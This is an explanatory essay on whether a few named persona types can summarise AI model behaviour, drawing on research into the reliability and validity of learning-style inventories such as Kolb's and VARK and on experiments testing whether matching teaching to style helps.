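# Can a few persona types summarise how AI models behave? Lessons from learning-style inventories

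## What a typology claims and how it can fail

A typology is a set of named types and a rule for assigning cases to them. Psychologists have built typologies of personality and of learning, usually with a questionnaire as the rule. Researchers and companies now do something similar for AI models, giving them type codes, job titles or named personas. A business choosing a model for customer service, or an evaluator testing one before release, would like to learn from a word or two how the model will behave once deployed. Can a short list of named types tell them that? Learning-style inventories, questionnaires that assign a learner a preferred way of learning, are a useful precedent because researchers have tested them for decades and most teachers still believe in them.

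### Where learning styles came from, and why they last

The best-known scheme sorts learners into visual, auditory and kinesthetic types, the last supposedly learning through movement. *The long origins of the visual, auditory, and kinesthetic learning style typology* (2023) traces its vocabulary to psychological work on mental imagery and word recall in the 1910s. Remedial reading researchers developed the scheme between the 1920s and 1950s for students with learning disabilities. Educators applied it to teaching urban youth in the 1960s, formal questionnaires followed in the 1970s, and by the 2000s teachers could find free versions online. Over that time, a tool for children who struggled to read became a claim about all learners in all subjects, an extension that the research only partly supported.

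Pashler, McDaniel and colleagues (2008), in *Learning Styles*, trace type-based schemes back to the psychiatrist Carl Jung through the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, a personality test whose success encouraged others to build learning-style tests on the same plan. Most of these schemes put people into groups instead of giving them graded scores. Coffield, Moseley and colleagues (2004), in *Should we be using learning styles?*, counted 71 models, of which Kolb's Learning Style Inventory was among the most widely used. They observed that creators of successful instruments earned so much from them that criticism tended to be unwelcome. In 2008, according to Pashler and colleagues, one vendor charged about $5 per student for a questionnaire and $1,225 per trainee for a basic certification course.

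This can be rather less impressive in a classroom. Coffield and colleagues describe a catering course where a lecturer handed out a questionnaire with no author or source on it. One student said he was a pragmatist "and a bit of something or other – activist", which he took to mean that he liked talking and disliked boring books. The class never returned to the subject in two years, but inspectors still commended the college for diagnosing its students' learning styles.

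Most teachers surveyed believe that students learn better when teaching matches their learning style. Newton and Salvi (2020), in *How Common Is Belief in the Learning Styles Neuromyth*, pooled surveys of 15,405 educators in 18 countries and found that 89.1% held this belief, with no sign of decline between 2009 and early 2020. Newer surveys have found similar rates. In a study by Adiguzel, Potvin and colleagues (2025), *Belief in neuromyths among primary school teachers*, over 90% of 1,257 primary teachers in 11 countries agreed with learning-styles theory, and teacher training was one of the main places they had learned it. Pesantez Aviles, Torres-Toukoumidis and colleagues (2026), in *Educational neuromyths in higher education*, found 90.7% agreement among 269 university teachers in Ecuador, and Ashman (2026), in *Curios of the week #188*, reports that 88% were in favour in a poll of 377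 Australian teachers.

These figures probably overstate belief in matching somewhat. Many of the samples were small and recruited by convenience, and Newton and Salvi point out that the usual survey statement about matching closely resembles the milder claim that learners have preferences, which some respondents may have had in mind. Classroom practice is even less certain. In the Newton and Salvi review, about the same share of educators reported using matching as believed in it. But in *Has the use of VAK (learning styles) changed in classrooms since 2018?*, a report from the teacher survey app Teacher Tapp, only 13% of users said they varied their lessons by visual, auditory and kinesthetic style, down from about 18% in 2018. Among less experienced users, 46% did not know what the term meant.

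Pashler and colleagues suggest that belief in learning styles lasts because people enjoy finding out what type of person they are, parents want schools to treat their children as individuals, and it is more comfortable to blame a poor result on badly fitted teaching than on a lack of ability or effort. *Why educators endorse a neuromyth* adds that people do have a preferred medium, and many wrongly infer that they must learn best in it. General knowledge about the brain seems to do little to prevent the belief. In the Ecuadorian sample, teachers who accepted more of the true statements about learning tended, weakly, to accept more of the myths.

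### Models, deployed models and personas

Classifying AI models is less familiar than classifying students. A language model is a neural network, in effect a very large set of adjustable numbers (its weights) that turns input text into a prediction. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) describes the training objective as predicting the next word, given a sequence of words from a large body of human-written text. Strictly, the unit is a token, which may be a word or part of one. To produce a reply, software runs the network on the text so far, obtains a probability for each possible next token, picks one, appends it and repeats. The pick usually involves chance, so the same question can get different answers.

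Users usually interact with a deployed model, which is the trained weights together with the settings, instructions and tools they run with. The settings include how much randomness goes into choosing each word, and the tools might be web search or access to a user's files. The instructions usually include a system prompt, which is text that a developer places before the user's first message. One business can run the same weights as a terse coding tool and another as a chatty shopping assistant, so a type that fits one of these deployed models may not fit the other.

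The word "persona" can confuse because it has two senses. It can mean a label that an observer gives to a model's behaviour, or a role that the model plays. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) uses it for roles. On this account, a model learns to simulate many characters during pre-training, the first stage, in which it learns to predict text. Later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. In a plain-language version, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, explains that the user's request fills one turn of a dialogue and the model completes the next turn as the Assistant would, so in an important sense the user is talking to a character in a story. The same model can represent many other characters, and those in Anthropic's research include consultants, ghosts and hermits.

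The role a model is given can differ from the behaviour an observer would label. *ANIMASK* (2026) studied models playing characters in simulated stories. At each decision point, it compared what the character had done with what the model would do without the assigned persona. The model followed the persona largely because the persona called for what the model would have done anyway. Where the two differed, the model's own choice was the more cautious one. How well a character came across in an interview did not predict how much the persona changed its choices. A description of the role is therefore weak evidence about behaviour, and it is safer to use "persona type" for a category that summarises behaviour and "character" for a role.

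### Types, traits and cut-offs

A test can measure traits, which are tendencies that vary by degree, and report them as scores. It can also assign a person or model to a type, a category they supposedly belong to, and report it as a name or code.

Suppose an evaluator gives several models the same 20 tasks. At one point in each task, the model can either check with the user or go ahead, and the evaluator counts the checks. Model A checks 9 times, model B 11 times and model C all 20 times. These counts are trait scores. The evaluator then adds a cut-off, the score at which a continuous scale splits into two categories, and calls models that check more than ten times "Guardians" and the rest "Pioneers". Model B now has the same name as C, which checked nine more times, but a different name from A, which checked only two fewer times.

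Chance makes the problem worse for models near the line. Suppose a model checks with the user 55% of the time, independently on each task. Under the binomial distribution, the probability that it checks on more than ten of 20 tasks is about 0.59. The probability that two rounds of testing give it the same name is therefore 0.59² + 0.41², or about 0.52, barely better than a coin toss. For a model that checks 80% of the time, the same probability is more than 0.99. The first model does not change between rounds, but its score typically moves by two or three tasks out of 20, and that small difference can change its name from Guardian to Pioneer.

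Someone deciding whether to release a model still needs a cut-off somewhere. But a cut-off that is convenient for that decision does not show that the models on either side of it are of two different kinds.

### Four questions to put to any typology

A typology makes several claims at once, and people easily take evidence for one as evidence for the others. It helps to ask about them separately:

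1. Do distinct categories exist?
2. Does the same case get the same type again?
3. Does the type predict behaviour better than the underlying scores do?
4. Does treating the types differently improve results?

If distinct categories exist, there should be many cases of one sort, many of another, and few in between. Researchers often look for categories with clustering algorithms, which group cases that have similar measurements. Finding clusters does not establish that types exist, because several common algorithms return as many clusters as the analyst requests, even when the data have no gaps. A factor, by contrast, is a dimension inferred from measures that rise and fall together across respondents. If the models that check with users most often also refuse more requests and hedge more of their answers, an analyst may infer a single factor of caution. Because factors group measures rather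 than people or models, finding five factors gives no reason to expect five kinds of model.

A test can sort people badly even when the categories are real. Human blood groups are distinct, but a faulty kit could report group A for a person one week and group B the next. Reliability is the consistency of a measurement. Test-retest reliability is how closely scores agree when the same respondents take the same test again. Researchers usually express it as a correlation, which is 1 when the two sets of scores rise and fall in perfect step and 0 when they have no linear relation. Internal consistency is how strongly the items of one scale agree with each other, which researchers can calculate from a single sitting. A questionnaire can therefore have high internal consistency and still give the same person a different result a month later.

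A stable label also does not show that a category exists. If we divide adults into "tall" and "short" at 170 centimetres, nearly all of them will get the same label next year, even though there is no gap in human height at that point.

Those height labels also help with prediction. Validity is the degree to which a score measures what its makers say it measures and predicts what it should. "Tall" predicts, to some extent, who can reach a high shelf, but height in centimetres predicts it better. Likewise, any type that a rule computes from scores contains no information that the scores lack, so it cannot beat the best possible prediction from those scores. It can beat a formula that is too simple, such as one that assumes behaviour changes steadily with the score when it actually jumps at a boundary. Such a jump would be good evidence for treating the boundary as real. Without one, the type's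 name may still be useful shorthand, though using it in place of the scores loses some accuracy.

Even if a type predicts well, it may not help anyone decide what to do. Suppose "verbal" students get higher marks than "visual" ones, but both groups learn most from a diagram with a spoken commentary. The label predicts marks, but every student should get the same lesson. Pashler and colleagues argue that different lessons are justified only if there is a crossover, meaning that the best method for one group is not the best for the other. Some proponents of learning styles now accept that this claim is separate from the claim that styles exist. Newton and Salvi quote Richard Felder, who gave his name to one of the common classifications, conceding in 2020 that matching lessons to styles has no rigorous research support, while maintaining that styles exist as common patterns of preference. Both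 can be true, because a person can report preferring podcasts to books year after year and still learn no more from podcasts.

Better results after a typology is introduced do not show that the typology is valid either. Sparks (2025), in *The Top 5 Myths Elementary Teachers Believe About the Science of Learning*, quotes the learning-sciences researcher Kristin Simmers on how this happens in schools. A teacher who used to rely on worksheets adds videos and hands-on activities in the name of learning styles and sees an improvement, possibly because the whole class now gets more than one medium. An AI company could make the same mistake if it sorted its models into five persona types, wrote new instructions for each type and credited the typology when performance rose. The new instructions might be better than the old ones for every model. To find out, the company would have to try each set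 of instructions on models of the other types too.

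## Kolb's Learning Style Inventory and changing type assignments

For more than 40 years, researchers have studied whether people who take Kolb's Learning Style Inventory twice get the same type. Its scoring is simple enough to work through by hand, so one can see why types change as well as how often.

### From rankings to a type

David Kolb created the inventory in 1969 for a curriculum project at MIT. His theory describes learning as a cycle with four modes: concrete experience, reflective observation, abstract conceptualisation and active experimentation, or roughly feeling, watching, thinking and doing. A learner takes in new material through direct experience or abstract ideas, then reflects on it or tries it out. According to Kolb and Kolb's 2013 manual, *The Kolb Learning Style Inventory 4.0*, people develop a preferred way of choosing among the four modes, and the inventory helps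 them identify it.

Version 3.1, from 2005, has 12 unfinished sentences about learning, each with four possible endings, one for every mode. The respondent ranks the endings from 4 (most like me) to 1 (least like me). Adding up the ranks gives each mode a score between 12 and 48. The scorer then makes two subtractions, abstract minus concrete and active minus reflective, and each difference can run from −36 to +36. Most people lean towards thinking and doing, so the cut-offs are not at zero but near +7 and +6, the middle of the range for 6,977 earlier users. Two cut-offs make four types:

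- Convergers (abstract and active) like finding practical uses for theories.
- Divergers (concrete and reflective) like generating ideas and looking at a situation from several points of view.
- Assimilators (abstract and reflective) like putting information into concise, logical order.
- Accommodators (concrete and active) like hands-on work and often act on gut feeling.

Suppose a student scores 34 for abstract conceptualisation, 26 for concrete experience, 35 for active experimentation and 25 for reflective observation. Abstract minus concrete is +8 and active minus reflective is +10, so she is a Converger. A month later she gives the same answers except in one sentence, where she gives the "thinking" ending 2 points instead of 3 and the "feeling" ending 3 instead of 2. Her abstract-minus-concrete difference falls to +6, which makes her an Accommodator.

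The ranking also limits what the scores can show. The ranks for each sentence add up to 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10, so everyone's four scores total 120 over the 12 sentences. A student who enjoys all four modes gets the same total as one who dislikes them all, and nobody can score higher on one mode without scoring lower on another. This forces the scores to correlate negatively on average. If the four scores have the same variance σ² and an average correlation ρ, the variance of their total is 4σ² + 12ρσ². Since the total is fixed, this variance must be zero, so ρ = −1/3. A negative correlation between "thinking" and "feeling" is therefore not enough to show that people who do more of one do less of the other.

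Kolb (1981), in *Experiential Learning Theory and the Learning Style Inventory*, conceded this to two critics but argued that the opposition in real answers was stronger than the format required. Filling in 1,000 answer sheets at random had produced correlations of −0.26 between the abstract and concrete scores and −0.35 between the active and reflective scores. Among 807 real respondents, the correlations were −0.57 and −0.50. This is reasonable evidence that people trade the modes off when they have to choose. However, when other researchers let 383 undergraduates rate each word separately, all the scales correlated positively. Kolb plausibly attributed this to people giving themselves high marks on every flattering word. Still, the type seems to depend a good deal on the questionnaire's format. Kolb and Kolb cite a 2010 comparison of the ranking format with two rating formats in which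 only 47% of the type assignments matched.

### Retests of successive versions

The first inventory had six scored items per mode, and its early retests were small. Kolb tabulated five. The one with the shortest interval was a 1979 study by Lester Geller, who tested 50 American students at foreign medical schools twice, a month apart. The test-retest correlations were 0.52 to 0.61 for the four modes, 0.70 for the abstract-concrete difference and 0.55 for the active-reflective difference. The other four studies each retested 18 to 42 people after three to seven months. In the study with the longest interval, no correlation was higher than 0.49. Kolb accepted that such results would not be satisfactory for a stable psychological trait.

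Later versions are more reliable, according to their manuals, and their internal consistency did improve. A 1985 revision doubled the scored items to 12 per mode and raised the average internal consistency to 0.81, and it has stayed near that level since. But Kolb and Kolb acknowledge that retest reliability remained low after that revision.

The evidence for better retest reliability comes from a 1991 study by Veres, Sims and Locklear, who scrambled the order of the endings. They tested 711 business employees and students three times at eight-week intervals, then repeated the study with another 1,042 people. The retest correlations ranged from 0.91 to 0.99. For the first group they also reported kappa, a measure of agreement between two classifications that is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect. Kappa was between 0.71 and 0.86, from which Kolb and Kolb conclude that very few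 people changed type. "Very few" is an understatement, because if the four types were equally common, those values would mean that between about one in ten and one in five people changed.

Also in 1991, Ruble and Stout gave another scrambled form to 253 business students twice, five weeks apart. Correlations between the two sittings averaged 0.54, kappa was 0.36, and 47% of the students changed type. Kolb and Kolb report both studies and call the discrepancy between them difficult to explain.

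A more recent Australian study, Newton and Wang's *What the malleability of Kolb's learning style preferences reveals about categorical differences*, supports Ruble and Stout. Newton and Wang offered version 3.1 of the inventory to 245 engineering, computing and architecture students in a compulsory design subject. The students could take it at the start, middle and end of one semester, seven weeks apart, and the three rounds produced 184, 186 and 96 valid responses. These yielded 309 pairs of results from the same student, with test-retest correlations from 0.28 to 0.59. The student's type changed in 159 of the pairs (51%), and in almost 15% it changed on both axes, for example from Converger to Diverger. Random assignment to four equally common types would have changed it in 75%. Some students contributed more than one pair, so 51% is not exactly the share of students who changed. From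 published tables, Newton and Wang calculate comparable figures of 47% for Ruble and Stout and 48% for a 1997 study by Loo.

The paper's abstract also reports that over 75% of participants were in the wrong category. This is the share of students whose own type differed from the type the class average would have given them, not the share whose type changed on retesting.

About half of respondents changed type in three of the studies, and far fewer did in the other. That study is the largest, but its correlations are oddly high, exceeding the scales' internal consistency, which is around 0.8 in the manuals. This can happen if respondents repeat their answers to specific sentences, perhaps from memory, rather than just expressing the same general preference again.

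No one seems to have settled whether type assignments are stable in the newer versions. According to the 2013 manual, no retest study of version 4.0 existed. *The Kolb Experiential Learning Profile* (Kolb and Kolb, 2021) reported new norms from 26,356 users but still no retest, and relied on the same two studies from 1991.

### Why moderate correlations move so many people

When the correlation between two sittings is 0.5 or 0.6, about half of the type assignments will change, which is hard to guess from the correlation alone. This follows from a short calculation, which assumes that the scores from the two sittings have a joint normal distribution with correlation r, that the cut-off is at the median both times, and that the two axes are independent.

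Start with one axis and rescale the scores so that the median is zero. The second score then equals r times the first, plus √(1 − r²) times an independent random part. If we plot the first score against that random part, every direction from the centre is equally likely. The two scores have opposite signs only when the point falls in one of two wedges, each with an angle of arccos(r). The wedges together take up arccos(r)/π of the circle, so

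P(same side twice) = 1 − arccos(r)/π = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

At r = 0.5, each wedge covers 60 degrees, so a third of people change sides on a given axis and two thirds stay. People keep the same type only if they stay on the same side of both cut-offs. If the two axes are independent, the share who do so is two thirds squared, or about 44%.

| Retest correlation on each axis | Same side of one cut-off | Same type out of four | Same type out of nine |
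|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 44% | 24% |
| 0.7 | 75% | 56% | 34% |
| 0.9 | 86% | 73% | 55% |

Even a correlation of 0.9, which few personality questionnaires would be ashamed of, leaves more than a quarter of people with a new type.

The assumptions are only roughly right. Independence is the least worrying, since the correlation between the two axes was 0.04 for the random answer sheets described in the manuals and about −0.2 for the version 3.1 norm group. The scores fit the other assumptions less well, and the cut-offs come from the norm group, not from the median of the class taking the test. The formula slightly underestimates how many students keep their type. From Ruble and Stout's correlations of 0.48 and 0.60, it predicts that 46% should, and 53% did. For the first seven weeks of the Australian study, it predicts 42%, and the actual figure was 47%. Errors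 of five to seven points are tolerable here because the question is why the share who keep their type is near half and not near 90%.

Over those seven weeks, Newton and Wang found a median shift of six points on the abstract-concrete axis and seven on the active-reflective one. Swapping two neighbouring ranks, as the imaginary student did, changes a score by two points, so a typical student made the equivalent of three or four such swaps on each axis. Scores on each axis had a standard deviation of about 11, which puts nearly half the class within seven points of the cut-off, so many of these students did not have to change their answers much to be assigned a new type.

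Version 4.0 divides each axis into thirds instead of halves, making nine types, including one in the middle called Balancing. Kolb and Kolb's 2013 manual presents this as a way to reduce confusion over borderline cases. It helps people in the middle of both axes, who no longer have to be classified as Convergers, for example. But the grid now has four cut-offs instead of two, so more people are close to one. The last column of the table applies the same assumptions to cuts at the thirds. At a correlation of 0.5, only about 24% of people would get the same type again, although many of the changes would be to a neighbouring type and would matter less.

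A person's type can change even when their answers stay the same. In the 2013 manual, someone with a difference of 10 on both axes is Balancing, because the active region begins above 11. In the 2021 manual, Kolb and Kolb recalculated the thirds from the new norm group, and the active region now begins above 9, so the same person is Acting.

### How reviewers judged the inventories

Kolb's inventory is not unusual among its rivals, though some did better. *Learning styles and pedagogy in post-16 learning* (Coffield, Moseley and colleagues, 2004) examined 13 of the most influential models in detail and grouped them into five families, ranging from styles that supposedly have a constitutional basis to strategies that learners adopt for a particular course or task. It placed Kolb's model in the fourth family, "flexibly stable learning preferences".

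In their shorter companion report, Coffield and colleagues noted that changes to Kolb's inventory had made it more reliable, but that there had been a long public dispute about it and researchers were still examining the third version. They considered Gregorc's Style Delineator unsuitable for assessing individuals, and found that Riding's Cognitive Styles Analysis had very poor internal consistency and retest reliability. However, they thought Vermunt's Inventory of Learning Styles could measure approaches to learning reliably and validly, at least among university students.

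The review also marked each instrument on four minimum criteria: internal consistency, retest reliability, construct validity (whether it measures what its theory describes) and predictive validity. Allinson and Hayes's Cognitive Style Index passed all four. Seven of the 13 instruments, including Kolb's, passed on retest reliability. Kolb's failed on both kinds of validity, and the reviewers found too little evidence to judge its internal consistency.

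The 2004 pass on retesting looks odd beside the studies above, and a later update had no new retest data with which to check it. For *Learning Styles Inventories*, Álvarez-Montero, Leyva-Cruz and Moreno-Alcaraz (2018) searched for studies from 2005 to 2010 and analysed 58 documents. They required every scale of an inventory to have an internal consistency of at least 0.80 and a retest correlation of at least 0.70. They found 20 studies of Kolb's inventory, but none had retested anyone, so they carried the 2004 pass forward. The results from Geller, Ruble and Stout, and Newton and Wang would not meet their retest threshold.

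Álvarez-Montero and colleagues changed Kolb's mark for internal consistency from "no evidence" to a fail. This is probably too harsh, or at least too simple. They count one study as a pass although two of its four scales fell below 0.80, and enter no result for another in which all four scales exceeded 0.80. Honey and Mumford's questionnaire, which is derived from Kolb's, kept its 2004 pass for test-retest reliability even though the only new study found, with 99 respondents, gave correlations between 0.46 and 0.70. Álvarez-Montero and colleagues warn that a single weak scale could make an inventory fail and that they did not distinguish between versions.

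The individual numbers they collected are more useful than the passes and fails. In one study of Felder's Index of Learning Styles, the scale for preferring concrete facts to abstract ideas had a retest correlation of 0.77 after two years and 0.72 after four. The correlations for the other three scales were between 0.47 and 0.61 after four years. Some of the preferences these questionnaires measure therefore seem to last longer than a semester, but 91% of the studies in the update did not examine retest reliability.

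### If style is a state

Kolb's older reply is that critics are testing for a fixed trait, which he never claimed learning style to be. In his 1981 paper, he argued that a learning style is a usual orientation that varies with the situation, so retest correlations should be lower than for a fixed trait. Kolb and Kolb went further in 2013, calling learning style "not a fixed psychological trait but a dynamic state", meaning a condition that changes with a person's circumstances.

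Kolb gave the example of an abstract person who becomes more concrete when looking at a painting, though still less concrete than a concrete person would be. This does not quite support his argument, because if everyone becomes more concrete in front of a painting and their order stays the same, the correlation stays high. It drops only if circumstances shift people in different directions or by different amounts.

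Kolb had some evidence that learning styles change with circumstances. When he sorted his five retest studies by the length of the interval and how much respondents' lives had changed in the meantime, the correlations tended to fall as both increased. They average about 0.6 in the two studies with little disruption and about 0.4 among mid-career managers seven months into a full-time degree. But the studies were very small, and because longer intervals tended to coincide with more disruption, they cannot separate the effects of circumstances and time.

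Kolb reported that two halves of the early questionnaire, answered in a single sitting, gave a reliability of around 0.8 for the two difference scores. If inconsistent answers within a sitting were the only thing lowering reliability, retests should also give about 0.8. Geller's retests after a month gave 0.70 and 0.55, so something else had differed between the two sittings. It could have been the students' learning style, their mood or how carefully they read the questions. Kolb admitted that reliability coefficients could not be used to distinguish a changing style from measurement error, and he proposed to judge the inventory by whether its scores related to other things as the theory predicted.

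In the Australian data, students were no more likely to change type over 14 weeks than over seven. By Newton and Wang's counts, 47% and 49% kept their type across the two seven-week intervals, and 50% kept it across the whole 14 weeks. If students had been moving steadily towards new styles during the semester, more of them should have changed type over the longer period. It seems more likely that their answers varied around a modest, fairly constant preference. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the later comparisons have fewer than 80 pairs each and the third round was online.

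A preference of that kind could be worth measuring, but it would take many sittings. If each sitting captures a constant preference plus unrelated fluctuations, and single sittings correlate at 0.5, the standard formula for combining repeated measurements gives the average of k sittings a reliability of 0.5k / (1 + 0.5(k − 1)). Reaching 0.9 takes nine sittings, and even then, as the table above shows, 27% of people would change type if they repeated the whole series.

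According to Newton and Wang, either the inventory measures a stable style unreliably, or it reliably measures a style that changes within weeks. The difference matters little to someone who wants to use the type. Either way, a lecturer who planned a semester around the first round of results in their study would have had the wrong type for about half of the retested students by the end of the semester.

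Kolb and Kolb would object to that lecturer's plan anyway, because their 2013 manual warns against using the inventory for selection, placement or assigning learners to different educational treatments. It describes sorting people by a single test score as stereotyping. The manual recommends using the results as a starting point for thinking about how one learns, which does not require the type to last. The inventory can therefore still serve this purpose under the state account, but it does not give users the fixed type that many believe they are getting. Since version 4.0, a respondent's report has included both a type and a "learning flexibility" score, which estimates how much that person's style changes from one situation to another.

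## Teaching matched to learning style

The types that Kolb's inventory assigns are unstable, but they might still be useful if students learned more from lessons matched to their latest result. Most experiments testing this have used inventories that sort people by the medium they prefer to learn from.

### VARK and the matching hypothesis

Neil Fleming and Colleen Mills introduced VARK, one of the best known of these inventories, in 1992. The letters stand for visual, aural, read/write and kinesthetic. VARK added the read/write category for people who like written words, who had no separate place in the older visual, auditory and kinesthetic scheme. Its questionnaire produces a score for each category, and researchers usually take the highest as the person's style.

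Rita and Kenneth Dunn's inventories are broader. In one of them, adults rate statements about, for example, whether they remember new information better after reading it or after hearing a discussion, and they get separate scores for preferences such as pictures, written words, listening and touch. Other researchers divide people into visualisers, who supposedly think in pictures, and verbalisers, who supposedly think in words. The labels can mislead, because a "visual" learner in VARK prefers diagrams, but in several of the experiments below the term means someone who would rather read than listen.

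People's stated preferences are somewhat related to what they choose. In an electronics lesson that Laura Massa and Richard Mayer designed, students' answers to preference questionnaires correlated with whether they asked for explanations in words or in pictures. But the relationship can be weak. Scientific American's *The Problem with "Learning Styles"* describes a study in which nearly 70% of students who had taken the VARK questionnaire did not study in the way their result suggested.

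Pashler and colleagues call the matching hypothesis the "meshing hypothesis" and define it as the claim that instruction works best in a format that matches the learner's preferences. They distinguish it from a broader learning-styles hypothesis, that people learn more when teaching takes account of their style in some way. The broader hypothesis could be true even if the matching hypothesis were false. For example, if visual learners learned more from text and verbal learners more from diagrams, it would still be useful for a teacher to know each student's style.

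### The crossover test

Pashler and colleagues say that researchers testing either claim must first sort learners into at least two groups by style. They must then randomly assign the members of each group to different teaching methods, so that stronger students don't all end up with the same one, and give everyone the same final test. The results support the hypothesis only if they show a crossover interaction, in which different groups do best with different methods.

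The invented scores below, out of 100, show why the last condition matters. Each school has equal numbers of visual and verbal learners.

| Learners | School 1: diagrams | School 1: text | School 2: diagrams | School 2: text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual | 78 | 66 | 80 | 62 |
| Verbal | 64 | 74 | 72 | 68 |

School 1 has a crossover, since visual learners do better with diagrams and verbal learners do better with text. In School 2, diagrams help visual learners more than they help verbal learners, and with enough students, that difference would be statistically significant. But everyone there does best with diagrams, so the school has no reason to find out anyone's style.

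In a crossover, visual learners score higher with diagrams than with text, and verbal learners score higher with text than with diagrams. School 2 has no crossover, because both groups score higher with diagrams, visual learners by 18 marks and verbal learners by 4. Matched lessons therefore gain visual learners 18 marks and lose verbal learners 4, an average gain of 7 over mismatched lessons. A researcher who reported only this average would appear to have confirmed the matching hypothesis. Yet matched lessons give the school an average of 74, while diagrams for everyone would give it 76.

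Even when a crossover is real, matching helps less than it first appears to. Matched students in School 1 average 76 and mismatched students 65, a difference of 11 marks. But no school would deliberately mismatch everybody, so the realistic alternative is the best single lesson. Here that is diagrams for all, which averages 71, so matching gains only 5 marks. In general, if a share *p* of students are visual learners, matching gains (1 − *p*)*b* over diagrams for all and *pa* over text for all, and its practical benefit is the smaller of the two. The same arithmetic would apply to a proposal to pair different users with different AI personalities.

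Pashler and colleagues accept one possible exception. If a method helps one group and makes no difference to another, it might be worth sorting people and giving the method only to those who benefit, for example if it is expensive. They found no such result in the learning-styles literature.

### What the experiments found

Rogowsky, Calhoun and Tallal (2015), in *Matching Learning Style to Instructional Method*, set out to follow this design. They recruited 121 adults from the New York area, aged 25 to 40 and all with a bachelor's degree, and gave them the adult version of the Dunns' inventory. By its rules, 37 were auditory learners and 31 were "visual word" learners. The other 53 fitted neither description clearly enough to classify.

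For the main experiment, the researchers assigned 61 of the participants at random to hear or read the preface and one chapter of *Unbroken*, a non-fiction book about the Second World War. The passage was about 3,200 words long and the recording lasted 16 minutes. Readers went at their own pace, but nobody could go back over anything. Everyone then answered the same 48 written multiple-choice questions, and answered them again two weeks later. The analysis covered the 41 participants with a clear style, whose average scores were:

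| Style and medium | People | Immediately | After two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditory, listened | 11 | 29.8 | 26.6 |
| Auditory, read | 10 | 31.4 | 28.1 |
| Visual word, listened | 10 | 34.6 | 32.7 |
| Visual word, read | 10 | 34.2 | 31.8 |

Both groups did slightly worse with their preferred medium on both occasions, although neither interaction was close to statistical significance. The experiment was small. Based on the published averages and standard deviations, the mean effect of matching on the immediate test was about −1 mark, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −4 to +2. The upper limit is about 0.4 standard deviations, so the study is evidence against a large benefit from matching but cannot rule out a modest one.

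Ability predicted learning much better than style did. Before the experiment, all 121 participants took a comprehension test with a listening part and a reading part. The visual word learners scored higher than the auditory learners on both. Among all participants, those with a stronger preference for listening tended to score lower on the listening part (r = −0.31). Scores on that part correlated at 0.61 with how much people later learned from the audiobook and at 0.70 with how much they learned from the text.

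Adults with degrees might have learned to cope with any medium, so the same researchers then tested fifth graders, aged 10 and 11, in rural Pennsylvania (Rogowsky, Calhoun and Tallal, 2020, *Providing Instruction Based on Students’ Learning Style Preferences Does Not Improve Learning*). Every child read one set of 13 short passages, listened to another, and answered written questions after each passage. The researchers varied which set each child read and whether reading or listening came first. The children took the learning-style inventory on the third day, so they could not have known their results while they were being tested.

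The researchers had usable scores for 107 children. Twelve were auditory learners, 22 were visual learners, and 73 (68%) had similar preferences for both. Again, the auditory and visual learners both scored higher when they listened, and there was no significant interaction between style and medium. Because so few children were classified as either type, the correlation across all 107 may be more informative. The strength of a child's preference for seeing over hearing was almost unrelated to how much better the child did at reading than at listening (*r* = 0.05).

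The visual learners averaged 39 on the tests and the auditory learners 29. The inventory's automated report advises auditory learners to tell their teachers that they need to hear difficult material before they read it. In this school, the advice would have gone to some of the weaker readers, who could have practised reading less as a result.

In experiments published in 2006, Massa and Mayer gave students a computer-based electronics lesson with help screens that contained either extra text or diagrams and illustrations. According to Pashler and colleagues, Massa and Mayer ran three experiments and tried nearly 20 ways of separating visualisers from verbalisers, including tests of both ability and preference. None of them produced the interaction that the matching hypothesis predicts.

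An earlier study, Mayer and Massa's *Three Facets of Visual and Verbal Learners*, may help explain why. They gave 95 college students 14 measures that were supposed to distinguish visual from verbal learners. In a factor analysis, style questionnaires, preferences in learning situations and spatial ability fell on separate factors. So students who say they think in pictures may not be especially good at using them.

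### Why the syntheses seem to disagree

There are far more studies of learning styles than these, and syntheses of them have produced very different results. Most syntheses use a standardised effect size (*d* or *g*), which is the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation. The largest disagreements arise because the syntheses address different questions.

John Hattie and Timothy O'Leary of the University of Melbourne reviewed 17 meta-analyses in 2025. Education Research Report's *Learning Styles, Preferences, or Strategies?* (2025) reproduces their main figures. The average effect in studies that tested matching teaching to learning style was *d* = 0.04, which is practically nothing. The average correlation in studies that compared style scores with achievement was *r* = 0.24. By the usual conversion, that corresponds to a *d* of about 0.5, so a reader who confuses the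 two kinds of study could easily conclude that matching works.

Hattie and O'Leary argue that many of the correlational studies confuse styles with strategies. Suppose a questionnaire asks whether a student relates new ideas to familiar ones. Students who say yes may get better marks, but they probably would with any teacher and in any medium. Whitfield, in *From Categories to Clarity*, points out that a correlation of 0.24 accounts for less than 6% of the variation in performance anyway. Hattie told EducationHQ that researchers had moved from testing the matching hypothesis to looking for correlates of style. For example, *Meta-Analysis of the Relationship between Learning Styles and Students' Academic Achievement* combined 98 Iranian studies and reported an overall figure of 0.19, with the smallest relationship for Fleming's styles, which VARK measures.

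Other syntheses combine experiments that may not test matching. Erdem and Kaf pooled 18 studies of instruction based on learning styles and found a large average benefit of 0.78. If such a study compares this instruction with ordinary lessons, the benefit may come from more varied materials, as in Simmers's example of the teacher who used to rely on worksheets. Only comparing matched with mismatched students can rule this out.

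Some disagreement remains even when the search is restricted to that comparison. Aslaksen and Lorås (2018), in *The Modality-Specific Learning Style Hypothesis*, found 10 suitable publications among 1,215 records. The average effect of matching was −0.09 for visual learners (confidence interval −0.74 to 0.58) and −0.27 for auditory learners (−0.87 to 0.32), neither of them significant. A 2024 meta-analysis of 21 studies and 1,712 participants found a positive effect of *g* = 0.31, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.57. The results conflict less than they appear to, because 0.31 is well inside the 2018 interval for visual learners and only just inside the one for auditory learners.

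The 2024 average has the same problem as the seven marks in School 2. In a 2018 experiment by Rassaei, for example, 62 learners of English read passages with either spoken or written definitions of new words. Averaged over four tests, auditory learners did better with the matching spoken definitions by about 2.2 standard deviations, while visual learners did worse with the matching written ones by about 1.4. Both groups did better with spoken definitions, yet the experiment contributes a positive average effect of matching.

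Across the 21 studies, matching helped at least two style groups on only 11 of 42 outcome measures (26%), even when counting any positive difference, however small. If matching had no effect and neither medium was better overall, each of two groups would show a positive difference half the time, so both would do so by chance on about a quarter of the measures.

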